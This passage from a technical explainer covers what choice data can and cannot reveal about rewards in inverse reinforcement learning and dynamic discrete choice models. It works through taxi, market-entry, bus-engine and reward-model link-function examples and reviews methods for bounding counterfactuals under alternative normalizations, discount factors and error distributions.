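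The plain reward is especially suspect because it predicts the same choice probabilities under any transition probabilities. If V is zero everywhere, it doesn't matter where an action leads. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods for inverse reinforcement learning implicitly treat V as constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator ignores the future. An analyst who used such a reward to forecast the effect of road works would find no effect, regardless of the data it was learned from.

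Other counterfactuals have a single answer. Suppose the airport pays the driver a bonus worth 1 unit of reward for each hour of staying there, and switching remains reliable. Under both rewards, the predicted probability of staying falls to about 0.59 at the station and rises to about 0.89 at the airport. The deposits still cancel because the bonus doesn't change where any action leads. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2015), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a counterfactual to have a single answer, which an analyst can check before choosing among the rewards. However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the analyst must know the reward up to a constant to get a guarantee that covers every small change in the transition probabilities.

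### The same result in economics

Economists knew about this problem well before the recent machine learning work. John Rust, whose engine model is the standard example, proved in a 1994 handbook chapter that choices do not determine the reward in such models. His course handout *Econ 560a Assignment 1* describes a very broad version of the result, in which essentially any decision rule is optimal under some utility function and some beliefs.

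Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, studied what an analyst must assume in a two-period model before the choice probabilities determine the remaining rewards. The analyst must specify the discount factor, the distribution of choice errors, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action. For each set of assumptions, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the data. The resulting models all fit equally well, so the data can't be used to choose among the assumptions. *Identification of discrete choice dynamic programming models with nonparametric distribution of unobservables* reaches the same conclusion for Rust's class of models, where even an analyst who knows the error distribution must assume a form for the reward of one action.

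Choice probabilities identify differences in Q between actions. Because Q includes future rewards, these equal the differences in immediate reward only for a driver who cares about nothing beyond the current hour.

Magnac and Thesmar also found something that the data do determine once the analyst has fixed the discount factor and the error distribution. It is the difference in value between two plans that end with the reference action. With "stay" as the reference, one plan for the taxi driver is to switch to the airport, stay there for the next hour, and choose freely afterwards. The other is to stay at the station for both hours and then choose freely. Leaving out the choice errors in those two hours, the plan to visit the airport is worth 1.81 less under the plain reward:

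(−1.61 − 0.9 × 0.69) − (−0.22 − 0.9 × 0.22) = −1.81

The deposit reward also gives −1.81 after including the value of 10 for ending up at the airport. A user who needs only this comparison doesn't have to know which reward is right.

### When a simpler form shrinks the set

Analysts rarely let the reward vary freely across states and actions. They restrict its form, which can leave only one permitted reward that fits the data. Part of an audit is checking whether the data could have contradicted the restriction.

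A common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. The taxi driver would then earn the same in the current hour from staying as from switching, so the choice could depend only on the values of the two places. The driver would therefore choose the station with the same probability from either place, and the two probabilities of staying would add up to 1. The observed probabilities, 0.8 and 0.5, add up to 1.3, so no reward of this form fits the driver's behavior. Cao and colleagues give the general version of this test, a set of linear equations with more equations than unknowns.

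If the probabilities had been 0.8 and 0.2, the driver's choices would have satisfied the equation. The state-only form would then determine the reward up to a constant, with an hour at the station worth 1.54 more than an hour at the airport. Satisfying the equation would be some evidence for the form, since a reward without this restriction would do so only by coincidence. It would not be proof, because setting V = 0 in the formula would still give an action-dependent reward that fits the data perfectly.

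Even when the reward is correctly assumed to depend only on the state, the data may not determine a single reward. Cao and colleagues show that when an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, the reward can be determined only if the choices link all the states. Two states are linked if a person somewhere has to choose between them, or if a chain of such choices connects them. If two states are not linked, the behavior contains no information about their relative value.

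Another restriction is that the reward stays the same over time in a problem with a known end. In 2021, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues studied when this makes the reward unique in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Cao and colleagues extended their result to environments with random transitions. Behavior near the end separates immediate rewards from future ones. Suppose the taxi driver's shift ends at a known time and nothing matters afterwards. In the last hour, the driver stays with probability 0.8 at the station and 0.5 at the airport, based only on immediate rewards. In the hour before, the driver stays at the station with probability 0.9. The log odds of staying there are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the earlier hour and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the last, a difference of 0.81. Since the reward is the same in both hours, only the value of the last hour can explain this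 difference. Dividing by the discount factor of 0.9 shows that the station must be worth 0.81/0.9 = 0.90 more than the airport at the start of the last hour.

The data can also contradict this restriction. If the station is worth 0.90 more, the probability of staying at the airport in the second-to-last hour must be 0.31. Any other figure would mean that the reward changes over time, the driver cares about where the shift ends, or some other part of the model is wrong. Magnac and Thesmar conclude that a known end date adds no identifying power, but they allow rewards to differ between periods. The extra information in the taxi example comes from assuming that rewards stay the same.

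The most common restriction is to make the reward a weighted sum of features. Suppose the reward adds one weight for each hour the driver begins at the airport and another for each attempt to switch. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition for a unique solution is that no combination of the features can reproduce a potential-shaping change, and it holds here. The original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 give weights of −0.55 for the airport and −0.69 for switching. With these weights, the predicted probabilities of staying during the road works are 0.79 and 0.52.

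The data support that forecast no better than the earlier ones, even though both weights have sensible signs and only one pair of weights fits. Two weights can fit any two probabilities exactly, so nothing the driver did could have contradicted the assumed form. The condition for uniqueness depends only on the features and the transition probabilities, so the analyst could have checked it before observing any choices. The assumption accounts for all of the narrowing from a range that includes 0.92 and 0.26 to the single pair 0.79 and 0.52.

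The same kind of form is much easier to test in a larger problem. If the bus manager's reward has two weights, one for mileage and one for the price of an engine, those two weights have to fit 1,000 observed probabilities, and most incorrect forms would fit badly. Magnac and Thesmar note that analysts can test parametric restrictions of this kind, but the test takes the discount factor and the error distribution as given. A poor fit might therefore result from either of those assumptions rather than from the features, and a good fit supports the form only over the mileages at which the manager made choices.

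## Checking whether a normalization or discount factor changes the answer

Softmax behavior leaves one free number per state in the reward, so economists need a rule for choosing one reward. They usually set the reward of one action, such as staying out of a market, to zero in every state. They also fix the discount factor β instead of estimating it. Most studies use a value between 0.9 and 0.99, according to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026).

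Setting the reference action's reward to zero is a convention from models of one-off choices, where it doesn't affect predictions. A commuter's choice between bus and train, for example, depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. In a sequential problem, the reference action's reward also affects how much each state is worth. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, explain that a wrong value for this reward therefore biases predictions of what happens when the discount factor or the transition probabilities change.

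Researchers fix the discount factor β partly to save time. *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Lau, 2024) notes that they often take β from related papers or market rates of return, and that estimating a full model even once can take days or weeks.

Magnac and Thesmar's result implies that choice data alone can't show whether the normalization or the discount factor is right. With J states, the standard model has J + 1 more unknowns than equations. Setting one action's reward to zero in every state supplies J of the missing equations, and fixing the discount factor β supplies the last.

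### Two sets of costs that produce the same behavior

Suppose a firm decides at the start of each year whether to operate that year. If it operates, it earns revenue of 1.35 and pays a fixed cost, plus an entry cost if it did not operate the year before. If it operated the year before and now stops, it sells its equipment immediately for the resale value and pays no fixed cost. If it stays out, it gets 0. The discount factor is 0.95, and all amounts are in units of the choice-error scale σ. The analyst knows the revenue from company accounts but has to infer the fixed cost, entry cost and resale value from entry and exit.

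| | Resale value of 4 | Resale value of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | 1 | 1.2 |
| Entry cost | 10 | 6 |
| Probability that an operating firm exits | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Probability that an outside firm enters | 4.7% | 4.7% |

A firm that pays 10 to enter and gets 4 back when it leaves loses 6 for good. While it operates, it also has 4 invested in equipment, and waiting another year to get that money back costs (1 − 0.95) × 4 = 0.2, so a fixed cost of 1 with resale is equivalent to a fixed cost of 1.2 without it. In general, a fixed cost F, entry cost E and resale value S produce the same behavior as a fixed cost of F + (1 − β)S, an entry cost of E − S and no resale value. This is potential shaping, with Φ = 4 in this example for a firm that operated last year and 0 for any other.

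Now suppose the government pays 1 to every firm that enters. The entry cost falls from 10 to 9 in one version and from 6 to 5 in the other. The two versions are still equivalent, so they give the same prediction.

The result is different if higher interest rates reduce the firm's discount factor to 0.90. Waiting a year to recover 4 then costs 0.4, so the equivalent fixed cost without resale rises to 1.4. An analyst who has set the resale value to zero will keep using 1.2.

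| | Resale value of 4 | Resale value of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry subsidy of 1: probability of entry | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Entry subsidy of 1: probability of exit | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Discount factor of 0.90: probability of entry | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Discount factor of 0.90: probability of exit | 19.8% | 9.8% |
| Discount factor of 0.90: long-run share of years operating | 5% | 19% |

Before either change, the firm operates in half of all years. Both versions predict that this share falls steeply when the discount factor drops, but the exit rate is twice as high in one as in the other.

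### A test for each target quantity

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) applies the sufficiency test of Skalse and colleagues to normalizations. A quantity does not depend on the normalization only if it is constant across all values of the unknowns that are equivalent under the model's equations and assumptions. If it varies, the analyst can report a single number only because of the normalization, and another equally valid normalization would give a different number.

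Gao holds all the model's assumptions fixed, including the family of the error distribution, so choosing between logit and probit counts as a modeling decision, not a normalization. A quantity must pass Gao's test for the data to determine it, but passing is not enough, because the model may be ambiguous for other reasons.

Gao applies the rule to three common kinds of model:

| Model | Safe | Unsafe |
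|---|---|---|
| Choice between two options | Choice probabilities; effect of a characteristic on those probabilities; ratios of coefficients, excluding the intercept | Level of utility; average change in utility; percentage change in utility |
| Demand for competing products | Market shares; price elasticities; share of a product's lost buyers who switch to a given rival | Level of utility; level of consumer surplus; percentage change in consumer surplus |
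| Formation of links in a network | Probability of a link; ranking of people by their tendency to form links | Level of each person's tendency to form links |

Consumer surplus is the benefit that buyers get beyond what they pay. In the standard logit model, normalization does not affect the change in consumer surplus in money terms, because the arbitrary zero point cancels in the subtraction and the arbitrary scale cancels against the price coefficient. Gao warns that the scale may not cancel when tastes vary between buyers.

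Percentage changes are particularly risky because their denominator depends on where zero is set. In Gao's illustration, warming from 1°C to 11°C is a 1,000% increase in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvins. In the entry example, a firm that operated last year is worth 7.97 if the resale value is 4 and 3.97 if it is zero. The entry subsidy adds 0.42 in both versions, since the firm might leave and later re-enter, but that is a 5% gain in the first and an 11% gain in the second.

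Some restrictions that researchers call normalizations are assumptions. Gao cites models of how children acquire skills, in which researchers fix the scale of the unobserved skill in every period. This is harmless if the production function is fully flexible, but some common functional forms already determine how the scales of different periods relate. With those forms, fixing the scale in every period restricts the model and can bias the estimates.

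### Which policy predictions survive

*Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2014) showed that the usual data are not enough to tell fixed costs, entry costs and resale values apart, so applied researchers generally set one of the three to zero. As Aguirregabiria and colleagues summarize the results, this normalization does not bias predictions about a policy that adds a known amount to profits. But it can badly bias the predicted effects of changes in transition probabilities or the discount factor, and may even reverse their sign.

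If the government pays 10% of the entry cost instead of a fixed 1, the policy fails the test because the subsidy is no longer a known amount. It is worth 1 if the entry cost is 10, but only 0.6 if the entry cost is 6. The predicted probability of entry is 8.5% in the first case and 6.8% in the second.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues extended the analysis to nearly any counterfactual that applied researchers use, including proportional changes in payoffs and changes in the available actions. They illustrated it with a numerical model of entry and exit and an empirical model of agricultural land use.

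When several firms respond to each other, even a policy that adds a known amount to payoffs can have an ambiguous effect, according to Aguirregabiria and colleagues' account of a 2017 paper by Kalouptsidi and colleagues. A subsidy to one firm changes how often it enters. For its rivals, this is like a change in the transition probabilities, and their response depends on the reference payoffs that the analyst has fixed by convention.

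When a prediction fails the test, the analyst can still put bounds on it. In the entry example, if the fixed cost and resale value must be at least zero, the resale value can be anywhere from 0 to 24, with an entry cost between 6 and 30. If the discount factor fell to 0.90, the predicted exit rate could then be anywhere from 10% to 66%. Also assuming that equipment resells for at most half the entry cost caps the resale value at 6 and narrows the prediction to 10–25%.

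Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, give a general method for calculating such bounds and allowing for sampling error. When the target is a single number, such as a policy's average effect on welfare, the identified set is an interval, and an optimizer can find its two ends. They apply the method to export decisions by Colombian manufacturers and show how the identified sets shrink as the analyst adds restrictions.

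Data on firm sale prices can also help. In shipping, hotels and banking, companies often enter by buying an existing firm. In the example, a resale value of 4 makes an operating firm worth exactly 4 more, so sale prices contain information about the resale value that entry and exit decisions do not. Using these prices requires assumptions about transaction costs.

### Estimating quantities that need no normalization

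An analyst who only wants to compare policies can avoid choosing a normalization. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Lars van der Laan, Aurélien Bibaut and Nathan Kallus use the logarithm of each observed choice probability as the reward. This reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies if the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same, because potential shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount. It is also the reward obtained by setting V to zero everywhere, and it gave misleading forecasts for the taxi driver when road works changed the transition probabilities.

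Consider a firm that operated last year. The table compares operating forever with selling up now and staying out, leaving aside the choice errors.

| Reward used | Operate forever | Exit and stay out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale value of 4 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Resale value of 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Logarithms of choice probabilities | −0.97 | −3.97 | 3.00 |

The same method works when the analyst removes an action and lets people choose again from the remaining actions. Van der Laan and his co-authors allow flexible machine-learning estimates of the choice probabilities and correct for the bias these would otherwise introduce. In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014.

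Van der Laan and his co-authors then reanalyzed two classic studies without the original formulas for utility. One was Donna Gilleskie's 1998 study of acute illness, in which employed people decide each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They reconstructed 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 US survey of medical spending. The counterfactual rules out doctor visits during the first three days of an illness.

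| | β = 0.90 | β = 0.95 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in expected discounted visits | −0.225 | −0.225 | −0.232 |
| Change in policy value | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Reward for staying home without a visit on the first day (working without a visit = 0) | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

The predicted fall in visits is in the same direction as Gilleskie's original result and hardly changes with the discount factor. The reward for staying home, which does require a normalization, increases almost fivefold across the same range. Its confidence interval includes zero at β = 0.90 but is entirely positive at 0.99. A researcher could therefore report the effect on visits with some confidence while having little idea how much people value a day at home.

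Policy value leaves out the choice errors, which in the economists' account include a person's private reasons for seeing a doctor on a particular day, so a positive change in it does not mean that people would welcome the restriction. Once the errors are included, taking away an option can't make someone who chooses optimally better off.

The other reanalysis used Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller's 1993 model of contraceptive choice, with data on 2,104 couples. Removing sterilization as an option changed expected discounted births by less than 0.01 at all three discount factors, and every confidence interval included zero. Most couples who would have chosen sterilization switched to temporary contraception.

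### Narrowing down the discount factor

A prediction that is safe from the normalization may still depend on β. In the entry example, suppose the analyst keeps the resale value at zero and refits the original choices with a different discount factor. The entry cost is still 6, but the fitted fixed cost becomes 3β − 1.65. The predicted effect of the subsidy also changes:

| Discount factor | Fitted fixed cost | Probability of entry with a subsidy of 1 |
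|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.00 | 11.1% |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 9.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.20 | 8.5% |
| 0.99 | 1.32 | 7.8% |

All four versions fit the original choices perfectly. To learn about β, the analyst needs either more variation in the data or further restrictions on the reward.

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) studies a common source of variation, something that affects future rewards but not current ones. For example, a textbook's expected resale price affects whether a student should buy the book but not how useful it is this term.

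Suppose a second town is identical to the first this year, but everyone knows that revenue there will be higher by 1 next year only. Next year, 1.80% of operating firms in the second town exit and 88.1% of outside firms stay out, compared with 4.74% and 95.3% in the first. Apart from the resale value, which is the same in both towns, the advantage of already operating next year is the logarithm of the ratio of the stay-out percentage to the exit percentage. This is 3.89 in the second town and 3.00 in the first, a difference of 0.891. This year, 10.4% of outside firms enter in the second town and 4.7% in the first, which raises the log odds of entry by 0.847. Firms therefore give next year's advantage a weight of 0.847/0.891, or 0.95.

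The calculation is simple because leaving the market erases the effect of earlier decisions. Abbring and Daljord prove that this kind of variation gives a single discount factor in stopping and renewal problems, including engine replacement. In general, β also enters through rewards further in the future, and the resulting equation can have several solutions, though only finitely many if values very close to 1 are excluded. The assumption that current rewards are unaffected can also be tested. For example, if entry had been lower in the second town, no discount factor between 0 and 1 would have fitted.

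Hao and colleagues instead restrict the shape of the reward, for example by assuming that profits rise with prices or that costs are proportional to the scale of production. Such restrictions can narrow the range of the discount factor β without a normalization. In the entry example, a discount factor below 0.55 would require a negative fixed cost, and allowing a positive resale value would make that cost even more negative. Assuming that neither fixed costs nor resale values can be negative therefore rules out those discount factors.

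They applied the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. If a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability, the discount factor is between 0.681 and 0.848 for fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. That is below the conventional range of 0.9–0.99. The estimate depends on how the researchers sorted fields into types, but it is a good reason not to treat 0.95 as a neutral default. Lau cites a study of consumer goods that found even more varied discount factors, from 0.357 for mayonnaise to 0.999 for peanut butter.

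These methods also assume that the distribution of choice errors is known. Abbring and Daljord cite a proof that with almost no restrictions on that distribution, every discount factor fits the data.

### Measuring sensitivity to the discount factor

If the data can't narrow β enough, the analyst can measure how much the estimates depend on it. Lau differentiates the equations that define the fitted model, which gives the rate at which each estimate changes with β. This requires solving one system of linear equations, without refitting the model. In the entry example, the fitted fixed cost rises by 3 for each unit increase in β, so lowering β from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces the fixed cost by 0.15. The rate is constant in this example because leaving the market resets the firm's position, but in most models it changes with β.

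Lau applied the method to Rust's bus engines. The counterfactual is a 10% cut in maintenance costs, and the discount factors are monthly.

| Discount factor | Fitted replacement cost | Probability of replacement at the highest mileage after the cut | Gain in average welfare from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.15 | 8.9% | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 8.57 | 7.8% | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 9.64 | 6.4% | 0.93 |
| 0.9999 | 10.21 | 6.0% | 73.1 |

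Rust used a discount factor β of 0.9999 in the main results. At that value, lowering β by 0.1% raises the fitted maintenance cost by about 2.5% and reduces the replacement cost by about 0.7%. For the costs and the replacement probability, Lau's approximation is usually within 1% of a full refit, even when β changes by 0.01. It is much less accurate for welfare when β is close to 1. Starting from 0.99, its estimate of the welfare gain at 0.98 is off by 64%.

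Most of the increase in the welfare gain comes from adding up more months. Multiplying the total by 1 − β converts it into an equal amount per month, which is 0.019 at β = 0.95 and 0.007 at β = 0.9999. The total increases almost 200-fold while the monthly amount falls by more than half, so a report should state which of the two it gives.

For larger changes in β, Lau searches a range of β for the smallest and largest values of the target. With β between 0.7 and 0.95, the replacement cost lies between 7.81 and 8.57, and the probability of replacement at the highest mileage lies between 7.8% and 11.0%. Each pair of bounds took less than a minute to compute. The replacement cost rises steadily with β, so refitting the model only at the two ends of the range would be enough to bound it. Refitting only at the ends can miss the extremes of a counterfactual, because Lau found that some replacement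 probabilities rise over one part of the range and fall over another.

Lau also suggests looking for a breakdown point. In the entry example, the claim that the subsidy raises the probability of entry to at least 8% fails once β exceeds about 0.98. An analyst who assumed 0.95 would need evidence that firms are not much more patient than that.

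## Relaxing the assumed distribution of choice errors

Analysts who estimate the discount factor and developers who use the Bradley–Terry model usually treat the distribution of choice errors as known, and they normally assume it is Gumbel for convenience. An auditor should therefore check how much the target quantity could change under other distributions that fit the same choices. This check covers random errors; systematic bias, which pushes people's choices in one direction, is a separate problem.

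### A gamble whose value depends on the link function

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. A developer can release a cautious model that always gives B, or a risky one that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually maximize its average score, so they implicitly make choices of this kind. The risky model has the higher average reward if

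p × (r(A) − r(B)) > (1 − p) × (r(B) − r(C))

This means that p must exceed the B–C gap divided by the sum of the two gaps.

The gaps between scores can be inferred from preference rates only through the link function. If each answer's score has a random error, the link is the cumulative distribution of the difference between two errors. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley–Terry model, and normal errors give a cumulative normal curve. Under a linear link, the preference rate rises linearly with the gap until it reaches 100%. A Cauchy link has heavy tails, so very large errors are fairly common.

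| Link function | A–B gap | B–C gap | p must exceed | Predicted rate for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 100% |
| Normal | 0.25 | 1.28 | 0.83 | 93.8% |
| Logistic | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 93.1% |
| Mixture of two logistic curves | 0.33 | 2.82 | 0.90 | 91.3% |
| Cauchy | 0.32 | 3.08 | 0.90 | 90.9% |

Each link has its own units, so only the ratio of the two gaps can be compared across rows. The mixture represents a rater who is attentive for half of the comparisons (σ = 0.5) and distracted for the other half (σ = 2).

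Choosing a normal link instead of a logistic one makes little difference here. Heavier tails matter more, because a 90% preference rate implies a larger reward gap when big errors are common. If the risky model gives A 87% of the time, it is better under a logistic link but worse under a Cauchy link or the mixture. Some raters are sometimes inattentive, so the higher threshold is plausible.

Suppose the developer assumes only that the link is increasing and symmetric, so that if B beats C 90% of the time, C beats B 10% of the time. The threshold for p can then be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. It must be above 0.5 because the 90% rate shows that the B–C gap is larger than the A–B gap. The two rates don't limit how much larger it is, so any greater precision in the table comes from the assumed link.

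### What a third comparison adds

The developer can test the logistic form by asking raters to compare A with C. Odds multiply under a logistic link, so the odds of preferring A to C should be 1.5 × 9 = 13.5 to 1, or 93.1%. A rate of 97% would contradict the logistic link, and a rate below 90% would contradict every increasing link, because the A–C gap must be larger than the B–C gap.

Even if the developer knew the other two rates exactly, the test would need about 500 comparisons of A with C to shrink the 95% sampling margin to the 2.2-point difference between the logistic and Cauchy predictions. Shrinking it to the 0.7-point difference between the logistic and normal predictions would take about 5,700.

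Even if the rate turns out to be 93%, as the logistic link predicts, the threshold for p can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. For example, if the gaps are 1 and 1.1, the link passes through 60% at 1, 90% at 1.1 and 93% at 2.1, and the threshold is 0.52. If the gaps are 0.1 and 2, the link passes through the same three rates at 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the threshold is 0.95.

The link with gaps of 1 and 1.1 rises from 50% to 60% over a full unit, then from 60% to 90% over only a tenth of a unit. This would require errors to differ by just over 1 far more often than by any smaller amount. The developer could reasonably rule this out by assuming that small differences between errors are more common than large ones, so that the link never gets steeper as the gap grows. The rise from 60% to 90% must then cover at least three times the distance of the rise from 50% to 60%, which makes the B–C gap at least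 four times the A–B gap and the threshold at least 0.80.

With this assumption, the third rate constrains the trade-off. Adding the A–B gap to the B–C gap raises the preference rate by only 3 points, from 90% to 93%. The 30-point rise from 60% to 90% is at least as steep, so it spans at most ten times the A–B gap. The B–C gap is therefore at most 11 times the A–B gap, and the threshold is at most 11/12, or 0.92. Together, the third rate and the shape assumption shrink the identified set from 0.5–1 to 0.80–0.92, which neither could do alone.

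Different data could measure the trade-off without assuming a shape for the link, though the developer would still have to assume that the same link applies to every pair. Suppose the developer finds a chain of answers, starting from B, in which raters prefer each answer to the next 60% of the time. Each step is then as large as the A–B gap, whatever the link's shape. If the fifth step leads to an answer that ties with C, the B–C gap is five times the A–B gap and p must exceed 5/6, or 0.83. Reaching C would take four steps under the linear link, between five and six under the logistic link, and between nine and ten under the Cauchy link.

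### Finding the smallest and largest counterfactual

Few problems are simple enough for this kind of hand calculation. Christensen and Connault developed a general method for models with many choices, including models of sequential choice. The analyst starts from a convenient benchmark distribution, such as the Gumbel, and considers every distribution within a stated distance δ of it. One common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new density to the benchmark density. Shifting a normal distribution by half a standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.125, and shifting it by a whole standard deviation gives 0.5. The divergence does not depend on the units of reward.

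The analyst then keeps only the combinations of reward and error distribution that reproduce the observed choice rates. In their applications, Christensen and Connault also require the errors to have the same mean and variance as the benchmark, so that a change of scale does not count as a different reward. The analyst looks for the smallest and largest values of the counterfactual among the remaining combinations.

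Suppose that 60% of commuters take the train and the rest take the bus, and that a fare cut would make the train more attractive by 1 unit of reward. A logistic link puts the current reward gap at 0.41 and predicts that 80.3% will take the train after the cut. This means that 20.3% of commuters would switch to the train and 19.7% would stay on the bus. The data show that these two groups add up to 40%, but only the logistic curve determines how that 40% is split.

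If the analyst holds the reward gap at 0.41 and places no other restriction on the errors, the predictions are as follows:

| Largest allowed divergence δ | Share taking the train after the fare cut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3% |
| 0.01 | 75.8–84.8% |
| 0.1 | 66.7–93.8% |
| 0.29 or more | 60–100% |

Each neighborhood contains infinitely many distributions, but the analyst doesn't need to search through them. Christensen and Connault use a standard result in optimization, convex duality, to replace the search with a much smaller problem. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, the largest share is the minimum, over all λ and all positive η, of

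η ln E*[exp((k − λg)/η)] + ηδ + 0.6λ

E* is an average over the benchmark distribution. For each commuter, k is 1 if they take the train after the fare cut and 0 otherwise, and g is 1 if they take it today and 0 otherwise. The number λ enforces the observed rate of 60%, and η enforces the limit on divergence.

At δ = 0.1, the solution is η = 0.60 and λ = 0.31, and the expression equals 93.8%. This solution corresponds to an error distribution that multiplies the benchmark probabilities of being a switcher by 1.66 and of staying on the bus by 0.32, and leaves the other 60% unchanged. The analyst can plot this distribution and judge whether it is believable. The value of η is also the rate at which the upper bound rises with δ, so increasing δ by 0.01 would raise the bound by about 0.6 percentage points.

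The problem is convex, so it is easy to solve. It gains one unknown for each additional choice rate, and its size does not depend on δ. Christensen and Connault prove that the bounds approach the limits of the identified set as δ becomes large, so the same program covers everything from a slight relaxation to an error distribution of almost any shape.

The analyst must repeat the calculation for different rewards, and this outer search is usually not convex. Christensen and Connault start it from many points, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that they find the true extremes. Sequential problems also require the value of each state to be consistent with the error distribution. In a version of the bus-engine model with 90 mileage states, this creates 272 constraints. Moving 180 of them to the outer search cut the time to solve the inner problem once at δ = 1 from 44 seconds to about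 a quarter of a second.

### How much the results depend on Gumbel errors

In a 2019 draft, Christensen and Connault applied the method to a monopolist that decides each period whether to operate in a market with high, medium or low demand. A subsidy reduces the entry cost by 10%. With Gumbel errors, it raises the probability of entry from 93.6% to 95.0% when demand is high and from 87.5% to 90.3% when demand is medium.

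With both medium and high demand, relaxing the error distribution could lower the predicted probability of entry no further than its value without the subsidy. The observed choices and the rest of the model therefore show that the subsidy doesn't discourage entry, but not that it has any effect. With high demand, the lower bound fell to the no-subsidy value at a δ of about 0.025, equivalent to shifting the errors by a quarter of the subsidy, and the upper bound rose to 100% at a δ of about 0.15. With medium demand, the upper bound stayed below 100%, so the model's structure does limit how large the effect can be.

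The same example shows that local sensitivity can mislead. For high demand and δ = 0.025, extrapolating from very small changes in the distribution gives a range of 92.7–97.2%. The low end would mean that the subsidy reduces entry, which the full calculation rules out.

In the draft, Christensen and Connault also study a tax in a market with two potential entrants. With normal errors, the tax reduces the probability that exactly one firm operates from 75% to 14%. When they allow other error distributions, the probability after the tax could be anywhere from 0 to 38%. A user could therefore rely on a large fall, but not on the figure of 14%.

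The final version of the paper applies the method to Rust's bus-engine model. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the model predicts a welfare gain of about 73 from a 10% cut in maintenance costs. The 95% confidence interval with Gumbel errors is 48.25–101.31. Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Supplement to “Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness”*, report that the intervals allowing for other error distributions are not materially wider. One likely reason is that the model has only two cost parameters to fit 71 replacement rates.

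However, Christensen and Connault took those 71 rates from the fitted Gumbel model rather than directly from the data, because at many mileages no manager in the sample replaced an engine, and the model does not allow a rate of zero. Their result shows that other error distributions consistent with that fitted model give similar welfare gains, but it does not test whether the fitted rates are right.

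Their other application constrains the parameters much less. Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss had estimated how much more a woman could expect to gain from the marriage market with a college degree than with only some college. Assuming Gumbel errors, they found that this premium rose between women born in 1941 and those born in 1968. Christensen and Connault set δ to 0.01, so small that the resulting error distributions look the same as the Gumbel when plotted. The range of possible premiums then included both positive and negative values for every birth year, so it was no longer possible to tell from the data even whether a degree helped.

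Most of this width comes from the reward parameters. For each birth year, ten parameters can fit ten marriage rates exactly under any given error distribution. A tiny change in the distribution therefore allows a large change in the parameters. When Christensen and Connault held the parameters fixed, they had to expand the neighborhood to δ = 10 or more to get ranges about as wide. An analyst who varies only the error distribution, as in the commuter example, can badly underestimate how much the results depend on it.

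Christensen and Connault then required the errors for different types of husband to be interchangeable, in the sense that the labels on the types don't matter. At δ = 0.01, the premium was now clearly negative for the earliest birth years and clearly positive for the latest. At δ = 0.1, the range for every birth year included zero again. The finding that the premium rose therefore depends on both this extra restriction and staying very close to the Gumbel distribution.

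Users of the method must also choose a measure of divergence. Kullback–Leibler divergence does not work in these two applications because the Gumbel distribution's tails are too thick, so Christensen and Connault used a hybrid measure. They report that two alternatives gave almost the same bounds as the hybrid for the marriage premium at δ = 0.01 and 0.1. For the bus engines, one alternative made the bounds 10–30% narrower for δ up to 1. These differences didn't change their conclusions, but anyone who reports δ should also name the measure.

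### Bus engines and doctor visits without a benchmark

Andriy Norets and Xun Tang went further in 2013 by treating the error distribution as completely unknown. They studied a version of Rust's model with a replacement cost of 5.07, a small maintenance cost that rises with mileage, and logistic errors. They asked what an analyst could learn from the exact probability of replacement at each of the 90 mileages. Many pairs of replacement and maintenance costs reproduce all 90 probabilities exactly, each with its own error distribution. Assuming logistic errors leaves only one pair.

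A higher probability of replacement means a greater advantage from replacing the engine, so the probabilities rank the mileages by that advantage. They don't determine its size unless the error distribution is known. Assuming that maintenance costs rise linearly with mileage and that managers plan ahead correctly narrows the possible sizes, but still leaves more than one.

Norets and Tang used linear programming to check whether any error distribution could make a candidate set of costs fit the data. Christensen and Connault note that this takes less computation than their own method when the target is the identified set of choice probabilities. But it works only for choices between two options and does not cover targets such as welfare.

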